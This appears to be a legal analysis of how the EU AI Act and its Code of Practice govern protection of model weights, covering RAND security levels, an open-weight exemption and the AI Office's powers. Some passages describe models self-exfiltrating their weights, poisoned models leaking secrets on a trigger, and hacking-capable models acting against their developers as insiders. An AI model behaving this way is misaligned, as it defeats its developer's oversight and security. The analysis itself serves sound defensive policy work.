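The strongest downloadable model in late 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot in Beijing. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, reported that it led all such models on an index by the independent tester Artificial Analysis on 3 December. Moonshot released the model on 23 October but did not publish the weights until 4 November. If a signatory had a private model slightly less capable than Kimi K3.1 Pro but better than every earlier model with public weights, Commitment 6 would have covered it on 3 November but not on 4 November, even though neither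 the model nor the company's security had changed.

Each stronger open release raises the line in this way. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are still ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the promises still cover them. But if open models trail the best private ones by, say, eight months, a company that trains a record-setting model has promised to protect it for about eight months. Older models that companies still sell are the most likely to be exempt already. Many of them still count as models with systemic risk, because the Act's presumption depends on the computing power used in training, not on how they compare with newer models.

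The wording does not require that the open model's developer chose to publish it. If a thief posted stolen weights on a public website, other companies might be able to rely on the leaked model to exempt their own weaker models. The developer's promise to protect the leaked model would arguably end too, since it lasts only until the weights are publicly available.

The argument for the exemption is that stealing an exempt model would add little danger. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack has no reason to steal a model from a well-guarded company when a better one is available for free. Strict security also costs money and slows research, and a company with few security engineers may protect the public better by assigning them to its most capable models. The exemption fits the Code's principle that measures should be proportionate to systemic risk.

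The argument is weaker if thieves have other aims. Stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques used to build a model, even if its overall performance is no longer impressive. They can also help an attacker defeat the safeguards of a product still in use, because inputs that get past those safeguards are easier to find with the weights than through a chat window. A company that stopped checking access to its older models might also leave intruders a way into the systems that hold its newer ones.

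The exemption also covers only the Code's requirements. Article 55 requires adequate protection for every model with systemic risk and makes no exception for those that lag behind open models. A signatory could argue that light protection is adequate where theft would add little risk, and the Commission's confirmation of the Code supports that argument. But following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office could still disagree.

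Commitment 6 does not specify a test for deciding whether one model is inferior to another, or say whether to compare average performance or each ability separately. This matters for models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. A private model could be worse than Kimi K3.1 Pro at mathematics, writing and most other tasks and still score 88% on that test. It would be exempt if the comparison used average performance, even though a criminal who stole it would gain a better hacking tool than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

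Scores also depend on how testers run a model. Extra computing time, software tools or further training can reveal abilities that a simple test misses. A company has an incentive to give more of this help to the open model than to its own, because a low score for its own model would free it from the commitment.

Appendix 2.2 of the Code sets a stricter test for comparing models. It determines when a signatory may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one and so do less testing and reporting. The model must score no higher than the earlier one, apart from negligible or harmless differences, on benchmarks of both general ability and the abilities relevant to the risk. The signatory must also leave a wide enough safety margin for uncertainty. The private model in the example would fail this test because of its hacking score. Appendix 2.2 does not govern the exemption from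 Commitment 6, but the Code's principles call for interpreting every commitment in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. That favours comparing the dangerous abilities one by one.

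## Which attackers must a developer be able to keep out?

A developer that has signed the Code of Practice chooses, within limits, which attackers it must be able to keep out. Measure 6.1 of the Safety and Security chapter requires it to specify them in a Security Goal. The goal must cover "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". It must also reflect the current and expected capabilities of the developer's models, so a goal that suited last year's model may be too low for the next one. A developer that has not signed the Code does not have to set a goal, and Article 55 requires only that its cybersecurity be "adequate".

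The word "including" introduces the list of attackers and, according to the chapter's glossary in Zacherl's copy of the Code, marks a minimum. A signatory can therefore add attackers to its goal but cannot leave out any of the three groups. The glossary defines non-state external threats and insider threats in some detail, but does not define "other expected threat actors", the only group that could cover a foreign intelligence service breaking in from outside.

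### The attacker from outside

A non-state external threat is a hostile operation by a group roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals. The group spends several months and up to €1 million on the operation. It starts with no access to the developer but already has major infrastructure for cyberattacks, which could mean malicious software and a network of hacked computers that hide where an attack comes from.

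A budget of €1 million for ten people over six months is about €16,700 per person per month, which has to cover pay, equipment and any bribes. However, infrastructure the attackers already have does not count towards the budget and can be worth more than the budget. In RAND's example, a tool that uses a flaw in the Chrome browser to run programs on somebody else's computer might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. An attacker who already has the tool can use it against a new target for much less.

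The definition also has an upper limit. A gang of thirty hackers with €5 million would exceed it, and might spend that much to steal a model that cost hundreds of millions to train. A signatory has to plan for this gang only if the gang counts as an "expected" threat actor.

### Insiders, including the model itself

The glossary defines insider threats as hostile operations by "humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" that have access to sensitive resources inside the company. Its examples include senior managers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies who have infiltrated the company. It also counts accidental leaks, even though these are not hostile.

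This definition sets no limit on an insider's time or money, and it does not depend on whom the insider works for. If a foreign intelligence service pays an engineer to copy the weights, the engineer is still a person with access carrying out a hostile operation, so the case seems to fall within the minimum that every signatory must cover. A signatory could object that stopping an engineer backed by an intelligence service amounts to stopping a state, which the Code does not expressly require. The wording favours covering such insiders, because it limits outside attackers to non-state groups but sets no such limit for insiders.

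The glossary's examples also include self-exfiltration by a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe two other ways a developer's own AI could leak secrets, and security staff at leading AI companies see both as a growing concern. An internal coding assistant that can read most of the company's code might reveal restricted information to an employee who isn't allowed to see it. An attacker might also tamper with training data so that the finished model sends secrets out when it meets a certain trigger. The study concerns the know-how behind models, but an assistant that can read secret code may also find passwords or keys that protect the weights.

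RAND assumed that a human insider would have far less expertise and far fewer resources than a professional hacking team, and that access would make up for the difference. An AI model that is good at hacking, like the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, has both the access and the expertise, and its developer may run thousands of copies at once. Since the Security Goal must take into account what a signatory's models can do, the signatory has to contain a more dangerous insider each time its models get better at hacking.

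### RAND's five classes of attacker

The figures in the Code's glossary come almost word for word from a scale that RAND published in 2024. RAND sorted attacks into five classes, which it calls operational capacities, and defined five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop attacks of the third class and below.

| Security level | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget | What the attacker already has |
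|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| SL2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools and infrastructure |
| SL3 | Criminal gang, terrorist group, industrial spies or insider | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for an insider, access |
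| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored group or intelligence agency | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| SL5 | One of the most capable states, on a top-priority operation | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

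The Code's outside attacker matches the third class in team size, time, infrastructure and lack of access, and the budget differs only in currency. RAND also puts insiders in this class because stopping them takes a comparable investment, although some of the measures differ. The minimum Security Goal is therefore roughly SL3, although that level appears in neither Measure 6.1 nor the glossary.

RAND based the levels on interviews with 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff from leading AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building, and asked the experts how feasible each would be for each class of attacker. It then assigned each protective measure to the lowest level at which the attack it counters became feasible. Eight of the methods were probably out of reach for the lowest three classes but feasible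 for states. The experts agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about states, so the upper half of the scale is less certain.

RAND classifies operations rather than organisations. A developer at SL3 may well stop a low-budget operation in which an intelligence agency sends the same malicious email to a thousand companies. The same agency could spend a year targeting that developer alone, and defending against that would require SL4. Protection against non-state attackers therefore also stops some attacks by states, but not those a state takes most seriously.

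Even the right security level doesn't guarantee that a developer can keep an attacker out. RAND defines SL3 as a system that "can likely thwart" the third class of attacker. RAND's feasibility scores are for a single operation, so the risk is higher if an attacker tries repeatedly. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of 20 succeeded. According to RAND, the most capable states can each carry out more than 100 operations of the fourth class a year, across all their targets.

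A signatory could also carry out every measure listed in Appendix 4 and still fall short of SL3. The minimum measures RAND would expect at that level include protection of the whole supply chain, including hardware and software suppliers, and two independent layers of security. Appendix 4 lists neither, though it does list confidential computing, which RAND does not expect until SL4. Signatories must meet their Security Goal as well as follow the appendix, so a signatory that needs supply chain protection to stop a criminal gang has arguably promised it anyway.

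### Does a developer have to plan for states?

Neither Measure 6.1 nor the glossary's definitions of attackers mention foreign governments. A signatory has to plan for an outside attack by a state only if the state is one of the "other expected threat actors". The Code does not specify whose expectation counts.

Each signatory may be free to decide for itself which attackers to include in its goal. A company that sincerely thought no government would try to steal its model could then leave states out. Alternatively, the test might be objective, so that the goal must include any attacker a well-informed developer would expect. The purpose of Commitment 6 supports the objective test, since signatories promise enough protection to keep the systemic risks from model theft acceptable, and one that overlooked an obvious attacker could hardly claim to have provided it.

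Under an objective test, the developer of a leading model would struggle to justify excluding states from the attackers it must keep out. RAND cites reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and that the US Department of Defense set aside at least $3.7 billion for such operations in 2020. The director of the FBI implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers. RAND also notes that attackers have breached US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. This doesn't prove that a government is after a particular company's weights, but a lack of known attempts is weak evidence that nobody is trying. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public.

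A company that promises to keep out state intelligence agencies must spend much more on security than a competitor that does not, and it may be making a promise it cannot keep. If the AI Office let each company choose which attackers to list, it would give an advantage to the company least candid about the threats it faces.

A signatory can specify which state operations it aims to stop, rather than covering all or none of them. It might aim to stop ordinary espionage, which corresponds to SL4, but not the rare top-priority operations that only SL5 could stop. It would then have to explain in the Model Report why the remaining risk of theft is acceptable. It could argue that a state able to mount such an operation could soon train a comparable model itself. That argument is stronger for a model that rivals are about to match than for one well ahead of them.

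Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise organisations that may eventually need the two highest levels of protection to start planning now, because secure buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks take years to set up. They also say some of these measures might be impossible without government help. A developer that waited for evidence of a state attack before changing its Security Goal would then need years to meet the new one.

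RAND's analysis mostly assumes that the state attacker is foreign. It warns that a company will find its weights significantly harder to secure if its own country's intelligence services have a history of domestic cyber or physical operations. The Code does not address this case, and a company would find it hard to say in a report to the AI Office that it expects its own government to steal its weights.

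### How SL3 disappeared from the Code

Earlier versions of the Code specified a RAND level. Independent experts drafted the Code in four working groups, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group responsible for technical measures against systemic risk. The first draft covered safety and security in a single measure. After requests for more concrete rules, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gave security its own commitment and set a level that the drafters believed was appropriate, though they said they expected feedback on it. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from March, kept the level in different words, and the final text of July 2025 dropped it.

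| Version | Minimum attackers | RAND level | Attacks by states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second draft | Highly motivated, well-resourced non-state actors, including insiders | "In line with the RAND SL3 benchmark" | Signatories that expect them are encouraged to aim for SL4 or above |
| Third draft | Well-resourced, motivated non-state-level adversaries, including human and AI insiders | "At least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent" | Signatories commit to higher goals, such as SL4 or SL5, as detailed in the measures |
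| Final Code | Non-state groups of about ten professionals with up to €1 million, and human and AI insiders | None | Signatories must cover them if they are "expected" |

The minimum hardly changed when the drafters replaced the label "SL3" with RAND's description of that attacker, which is now in the glossary. A signatory must still aim to keep out the same kind of criminal gang. The figures in that description may be clearer than the label, because a company can no longer argue about what counts as "equivalent".

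The greater loss is that the final Code omits the third draft's examples of goals above SL3. The third draft contained a commitment to achieve such goals and named SL4 and SL5, both of which RAND defines by state attackers. The final Code is still stricter than the second draft in one respect, because signatories must include every attacker they expect. The second draft only encouraged signatories that expected state attacks to do more.

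The final Code is also broader on insiders, because it makes them a separate group. Both drafts treated them as a kind of non-state adversary, which would have made it hard to argue that the minimum covers an engineer paid by a foreign government.

The drafts also required signatories to protect unreleased "associated assets", which the third draft defined as information critical to training, such as algorithmic insights, training data and code. Commitment 6 in the final Code mentions only models and their physical infrastructure. It therefore probably doesn't cover a gang that steals this training information but not the model's weights, although recital 115 of the Act lists algorithms among the assets to secure.

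In its Model Report, a signatory must explain how its measures meet its Security Goal and how far they align with relevant standards or guidance. This is the only place where the Code still mentions RAND's study, which it gives as an example. A signatory can choose other standards or guidance, which makes it harder to compare two companies.

### Should the Code have kept a named level?

RAND itself makes the best case for fixed levels. General cybersecurity frameworks increasingly let each organisation define its own requirements, and RAND warns that organisations can end up with "wildly different conceptions" of what it takes to stop the same attacker. It considers this reasonable when a company risks only its own money, but a problem when a breach could harm society as a whole. That argument applies to models with systemic risk. Named levels would also give regulators and companies a shared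 vocabulary. They could easily compare a goal of SL3 with a goal of SL4, but may find it harder to compare two Security Goals written in the companies' own words.

RAND itself gives some of the reasons against referring to its scale in the code. It describes its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and expects them to need corrections over time. It also warns that rigid frameworks can lead an organisation to focus on a predefined list instead of its particular needs. Even experts disagree about whether a given system meets a given level, so a company and the AI Office could argue for months over whether the company's defences amounted to SL3. Referring to the scale would also have tied a European code to a document that a private US organisation can revise at any time.

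Most of these objections concern RAND's lists of measures, and they apply best to the second draft, which referred to the SL3 "benchmark". The third draft partly addressed them by referring to the SL3 "goal or equivalent", which specifies the attacker a company must stop but lets the company choose how. The objections are an even weaker reason to leave out states, because the drafters could have described a state attacker in the glossary without mentioning RAND, just as they described a criminal gang.

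Cost and feasibility are better reasons. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the policy researcher Brundage judged that big companies could mostly comply with that draft's most intensive requirements, which then included SL3. Nobody could have said the same of SL5 with much confidence. If no company can meet a commitment, companies might refuse to sign the code, or sign it and ignore the commitment.

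The final Code contains no explanation for the change. Industry lobbyists had complained that many of the draft commitments for the most capable models were too prescriptive and would lock in safety and security practices that were changing quickly. Removing a named level is consistent with that complaint, but the complaint was about the draft in general, so it does not establish why the drafters removed SL3.

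### What developers say about their targets

AI companies were linking security to particular attackers before the Code existed. RAND noted in 2024 that several, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had published policies that set out stricter safeguards for more capable models. The level of safeguards often depended on which attackers a model should be safe from, but the companies had not yet made concrete plans for the security measures. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* later compared the Code's third draft with public documents from over a dozen companies, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, to show which of the draft's measures had precedents in the industry. It did not judge whether any company complied.

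Public documents don't reliably show a company's full Security Goal. The company states the goal in its Model Report to the AI Office. Signatories have promised the public only summaries of their Model Reports and safety frameworks, with material removed to protect security and commercial secrets. They have to publish these summaries only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A company could therefore tell the AI Office exactly which state operations it does not aim to stop, and tell the public only that it defends against "sophisticated attackers".

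METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has shown what a more specific policy could look like. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* imagines a developer that follows the third draft and sets a different target for each kind of danger:

| If the model could... | Security target before developing it |
|---|---|
| Carry out cyberattacks as sophisticated as a state's, at no more than the cost of human experts | SL3 |
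| Help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons that could kill more than 100 people | SL3 |
| Roughly double the pace of AI progress, or cheaply replace junior AI researchers | SL4 or above |

The higher target for AI research is based on a scenario in which a leading state steals the model and uses it to speed up its own AI development. A state has more to gain from such a model than a criminal gang does, and its progress could create further dangers. METR also acknowledges that security measures for SL4 and above "have not yet been developed", although RAND has outlined them. If that is right, a developer that adopted the policy would have to hold back such a model until it had developed those measures itself.

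The SL3 target for cyberattacks looks too low. By definition, this model could attack computer systems as well as a state can, yet its developer would protect it only against criminals and ordinary insiders. If the model acted against its developer, it would be an insider with the skills of an intelligence agency. METR lists a model stealing its own weights among the dangers in this category, but the example sets no higher target for that threat.

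METR offers the example as a template, not as its view of an ideal policy. METR (2025) has since rewritten it for the final Code, which no longer requires developers to use RAND's levels.

### Is the €1 million attacker out of date?

The Code measures an outside attacker by people, time and money. This works only as long as ten professionals with €1 million can do roughly what they could in 2024, when RAND chose the figures. AI agents, which can carry out long series of steps on a computer with little supervision, are changing what such a team can do.

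In the RAND study *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents with humans in offensive cyber operations and reached the conclusion in the title. They also point out a gap in the evidence. AI agents have outgrown simpler tests, so realistic ones probably need active defenders, who can notice an attack and respond to it. A well-run AI company has such defenders, so an agent that succeeds against an unattended test network may still fail against the company.

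The study is most directly relevant to attackers at the bottom of RAND's scale. If an amateur with an AI agent can do what used to take a professional, more people can attempt the attacks that SL2 and SL3 should stop. With enough attempts, one would probably succeed, even if each is unlikely to. But professionals can use the same agents. If agents let each professional do the work of three, a gang of ten, which is within the Code's limits, would be equivalent to 30 professionals in 2024. That is between RAND's third and fourth classes.

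Whether signatories must plan for AI-assisted gangs depends on how they read the definition, which describes attackers "roughly comparable to ten experienced, professional individuals in cybersecurity". This could mean ten people using current tools, in which case the required protection rises as AI improves. It could also mean ten people without AI, which would keep the required protection the same even though a much smaller group could now match them. The first reading fits the purpose of the Code better, since defences against the criminals of 2024 would not keep the risk of theft acceptable in 2026. Even under the second reading, a signatory would have to consider AI-assisted gangs as "other expected threat actors". It could hardly say that it did not expect them, because signatories have to examine whether their own models could enable large-scale cyberattacks, and so know better than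 most what a criminal could do with a similar model.

RAND has not revised the figures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the five classes in 2026 with the same team sizes and budgets. But RAND warned in its original study that its estimates might understate the threat, because new methods of attack would appear and existing ones would become easier to use. The Code's figures will also stay the same until somebody amends the glossary.

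## What can the AI Office see and demand?

The AI Office relies on what a developer reports and on the powers in Articles 88 to 94 and 101 of the Act to judge how well the developer protects its models. Article 88 makes the European Commission solely responsible for supervising general-purpose models, which it does through the AI Office. The European Union confirmed this sole responsibility in the recitals of the AI Omnibus, which did not change any of these articles.

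### What arrives without a request

Signatories of the Code of Practice send the AI Office a Model Report for each model with systemic risk. Under Measure 7.3, the report covers the Security Goal, the measures meant to achieve it and any deviations from Appendix 4.

The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on the EU market. The developer may black out passages only where national security law requires it, so it can't withhold trade secrets. This exception could still make it harder for the AI Office to judge whether the Security Goal covers the right attackers, because US law might forbid a developer to share classified intelligence about a foreign state's attempts to break in.

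The company writes the report itself and can launch the model without waiting for the AI Office's approval. According to Zacherl's copy of the Code, small and mid-sized companies may give less detail, and one report may cover several models if the company cannot explain them separately. Because the report is due only at launch, the AI Office may know little about how the company protects weights it has already held for months.

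Incident reports can arrive earlier, since Commitment 9 covers the entire model lifecycle. Under Measure 9.3, a signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of model weights. But the company has to notice the breach first. A thief copies the weights and leaves the originals in place, so a company with poor monitoring may not discover the theft for months, if ever.

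Companies outside the Code do not have to write Model Reports. Article 55 requires them to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but sets no fixed number of days. It is unclear whether theft of weights counts, because the Act defines a serious incident by the harm that results, such as a death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. A stolen model may cause such harm later but probably not on the day of the theft, so a company could argue that it has nothing to report yet.

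### Monitoring, complaints and alerts

Article 89 allows the AI Office to take "the necessary actions" to monitor whether providers comply with the Act and adhere to codes of practice (law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Article 89 Monitoring Actions*). This covers reading published documents, meeting providers and following news of break-ins, but it probably doesn't let the Office force a provider to hand over documents or open its servers. The articles that follow attach conditions to such demands, and Article 101 contains no fine for refusing to cooperate with monitoring itself.

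Article 89 gives companies that build products on somebody else's model the right to complain to the AI Office. They must describe the facts, name the provision at issue and give reasons. Such a company might discover that it can open a storage folder meant only for the developer's staff, but it will rarely know much about how the developer protects its weights. Security researchers and former employees may know more but have no such right, though the AI Office could still follow up a tip from them.

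According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, the Scientific Panel may also send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. Evidence that criminals were trading the weights of a model with dangerous abilities would qualify, but a general suspicion that a developer's security was weak might not. After an alert, the Commission may use its other powers once it has informed the AI Board. The panel cannot demand documents from a provider itself, but it can ask the Commission to do so.

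### Requests for information

The AI Office's most useful power for checking security through documents comes from Article 91 of the Act, which lets the European Commission request the documents a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, as well as "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. The additional information is crucial for cybersecurity because the Act's own list of technical documents covers matters such as evaluations, adversarial testing and architecture, but not the defences around the model's weights.

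The AI Office could ask for a list of all devices that hold the weights, a month of access logs, the rules for background checks, or the report of a firm the provider hired to try to break in. It could also ask questions, such as how many employees can copy the weights without a colleague's approval. The provider can object that a request is not necessary for assessing compliance. That objection might work against a request for every employee's personnel file, but probably not against a question about who can read the weights.

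The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) suggests sending requests to all signatories as a routine check, rather than waiting for a specific failure. Routine checks make particular sense for theft, which may leave no visible failure. Christoph also notes that, under the Commission's guidelines, companies outside the Code can expect more requests and will have to give more detail.

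When the AI Office requests information, it receives the provider's own account. Logs can have gaps, and a rule that two people must approve every copy of the model's weights does not prove that employees follow it. The main safeguard is that the provider can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, even if its lawyers sent the answer. A false answer may also be easier to prove than inadequate security. If a provider writes that it encrypts every copy of its weights and investigators later find an unencrypted one, the Commission can fine the provider without settling what "adequate" means.

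### Does access to a model include the servers it runs on?

If the provider's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model to assess compliance, after consulting the AI Board. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks at EU level, and then it need not request information first. *Article 92* allows the European Commission to request access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned" for these evaluations, through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

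A provider could argue that this covers only the model's behaviour. On that reading, evaluators could question the model and read its code, but they would learn little about who can copy its weights. They could not inspect servers, access logs or staff vetting, because none of these is part of the model.

The Commission's procedural rules make this argument hard to sustain. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) allows the Commission to request access to model weights and "the infrastructure used for hosting" the model, among other things. Evaluators may receive every level of access that the provider's employees have, and the provider must not impose restrictions that materially impede the evaluation. The rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). In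 April, the industry association CCIA Europe (2026) had called for "significant improvements" to the draft.

The purpose of Article 92 also supports broad access. The AI Office may evaluate a model to assess compliance with any of the provider's obligations, including Article 55's express requirement to protect the physical infrastructure. An evaluation that left out the servers would be of little use for assessing cybersecurity.

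An evaluator with the same access as one of the developer's security engineers could check whether the stored weights are encrypted and which accounts can read them, search the logs for unusual copying, and compare what is on the servers with the developer's list of copies. These checks would provide much better evidence than a written answer. The evidence might still be incomplete if the developer rents its servers, because the request goes to the developer, which may not be able to see what the cloud company's administrators do.

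Staff vetting is harder to fit under Article 92. A background check is not part of the model or the infrastructure that hosts it, so the AI Office would have to request a provider's vetting rules and records under Article 91.

Access to infrastructure probably does not include the right to visit a data centre. Article 92 refers to "technical means", which suggests remote access rather than a visit. The procedural rules cannot extend the power in the Act, so the Commission would struggle to justify a visit with the word "infrastructure" alone. Officials who log in remotely can't see whether a side door is unlocked or whether an intruder has attached a device to a server.

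The evaluation can itself create a security risk. The Commission may require the provider to switch off logging that could record what the evaluators do, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. This prevents the provider from learning which weaknesses the evaluators are looking for and quickly fixing only those. But companies also use logs to detect theft. If an attacker took over an evaluator's account while logging was off, the company might not notice the attacker copying the model's weights.

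Having evaluators work on the provider's own machines, with the usual limits on how much data can leave, would be safer than sending a copy of the weights to the Commission. The rules allow this, since access only has to be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. The provider and the Commission could still disagree about whether a particular limit materially impedes the work.

### Who may carry out the evaluation

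The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can choose them through an open call, keep a standing list for later evaluations, hire them through public procurement or appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly.

When it assesses an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared owners, managers or staff, and contracts with the provider or any of its competitors during at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically exclude a firm, but they could be a problem for cybersecurity evaluations, because the firms with the most experience of testing AI companies' defences are likely to have worked for one of them recently.

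Experts must also meet the Act's criteria for members of the Scientific Panel, which include expertise in AI. A specialist in data centre security may not have AI expertise, so the Commission might need to appoint a team with both kinds of knowledge. The provider can object to an expert if it gives reasons. The Commission can end an expert's appointment if they are no longer independent or fail to keep information secure.

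### No right to enter the premises

Articles 88 to 94 give the AI Office no power to inspect a developer's premises. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives the Commission that power over the largest platforms. The AI Omnibus has added a similar power to the AI Act, in Article 75a, but only for certain AI systems. That article lets officials enter business premises, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary.

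Lawmakers added this power for AI systems in July 2026 but did not change the articles on models, so it is very hard to argue that those articles contain an unwritten inspection power.

The two sets of rules overlap, because the AI Office also supervises most AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model. OpenAI, for example, provides both ChatGPT and the models behind it, so the AI Office could inspect the company's European premises if it suspected that ChatGPT broke the rules for AI systems. It would have to tell OpenAI the subject and purpose of the inspection, so it could not use a complaint about the chatbot as a pretext for checking how the company guards its weights. If officials found evidence of unprotected weights during a genuine inspection, the AI Office could probably use it, because Article 75a restricts the use of information to "the purpose of this Regulation",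 which includes Article 55.

Article 75a covers only premises in the EU that belong to the company under inspection. If lawmakers extended it to models, officials could enter Mistral's offices in Paris but still not Anthropic's in San Francisco. They might also be unable to enter a European data centre where a developer only rents servers. A developer can invite the AI Office to visit, perhaps to settle a dispute. National authorities might have separate powers to enter under NIS2.

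### Can the Commission order better security?

Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the European Commission may request measures to comply with "Articles 53 and 54", which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU. This ground doesn't cover Article 55, which contains the cybersecurity duty, so the Commission cannot use it to request that a provider encrypt its model's weights.

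To demand better security, the Commission has to use a different part of the article, which lets it request mitigation measures only if an evaluation under Article 92 has led to "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". Suppose a developer admits, in reply to a request for information, that 3,000 employees can copy the weights of its best model. The Commission could not immediately request that fewer employees have access. The AI Office would first have to consult the AI Board and carry out an evaluation. It might even have to justify the evaluation as an investigation of systemic risk, because it may evaluate compliance only if the information it already has is insufficient, and the developer has already admitted the problem.

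Article 93 also allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The only condition is that this must be "necessary and appropriate", so the text makes it easier to take a model off the market than to demand better protection for it. But a court would probably reject a ban if a milder step could solve the problem. A ban would also do little to fix weak security, because the weights would remain on the same servers and a thief would keep any stolen copy. It would mainly be useful as a threat to a company that wants to keep its European customers.

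The gap may be deliberate, because the duties in Article 55 concern systemic risk and lawmakers may have wanted the Commission to show a serious risk before it interfered with how a company manages that kind of risk. It may also be a drafting mistake, since Article 91 names Articles 53 and 55 together. Christoph's summary doesn't mention the difference and describes Article 93 as a power to make providers comply with their obligations. A court would find it difficult to add Article 55 to a list that names only two other articles.

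The Commission can get around this gap by making a provider's commitments binding. The provider can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk during a structured dialogue, which the AI Office may hold before the Commission requests a measure. For example, the provider could promise to cut the number of employees with access to the weights by a certain date. It might even agree to let an auditor visit its data centres, which the Commission could not order. If the provider broke its promise, the Commission could reopen proceedings. But Article 101 does not expressly list breach of a binding commitment as a ground for a fine, although the Omnibus made it one for AI systems.

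In an emergency, such as an intruder still inside a developer's network, the Commission could try to order interim measures. The procedural rules allow these before formal proceedings begin, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests and the provider appears to have infringed any part of the Act, including Article 55. But a provider could argue that the Commission gave itself this power without lawmakers' authorisation. The Act authorises the Commission to adopt rules on how it conducts evaluations and proceedings for fines, and the articles on models do not mention interim measures.

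### Fines

The Commission can also fine a provider for inadequate security. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage determines the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

The Commission may fine a provider that infringes "the relevant provisions" of the Act, which most naturally include Article 55. It may also fine a provider that ignores a request for information, gives false answers, refuses access for an evaluation or fails to carry out a measure under Article 93. The maximum fine is the same in every case. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for refusing information or access, but Article 101 contains no such limit.

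To fine a provider, the Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A developer that lost its weights to a foreign intelligence service despite strong security may have done neither. One that knew about a serious flaw for months and did not fix it would have a much weaker defence. When setting the amount, the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made under a code of practice. The article leaves open whether signing a code should reduce the fine because the company made an effort, or increase it because the company broke a promise.

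Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The preliminary findings could help close the gap in Article 93, because a provider that learns exactly what is wrong with its security has a strong reason to fix it before the Commission decides. The provider can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

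The Commission has five years to impose a fine. If the infringement is a continuing one, the five years start when it ends. This helps because a theft may be discovered late. If a provider broke the law by leaving its weights unencrypted until March 2028, the Commission would have until March 2033. A request for information or another formal step restarts the five years, but the total cannot exceed ten years, excluding time spent in court.

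Article 101 gives the Commission no effective way to hurry a provider that keeps delaying. It mentions "periodic penalty payments", which grow each day a company fails to comply, but only in the rule on how to set the amount. It does not authorise the Commission to impose them. But for AI systems, the Omnibus allows daily payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover to make a company answer questions or submit to an inspection.

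### How the AI Office must protect what it receives

Anyone who obtained the Model Reports of all the leading developers could see which attackers each company did not expect to stop and where its defences differed from those in the Code. The AI Office's files are therefore a target for the same spies and criminals.

Article 78 requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to keep this information confidential. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* says this includes trade secrets and source code. Authorities must have "adequate and effective" cybersecurity and delete the data as soon as they no longer need it, according to Springlex's *Article 78 Confidentiality*. Lawmakers did not define "adequate" here or in Article 55. The Commission may also keep the data for a long time, because it can need evidence for as long as it can still impose a fine.

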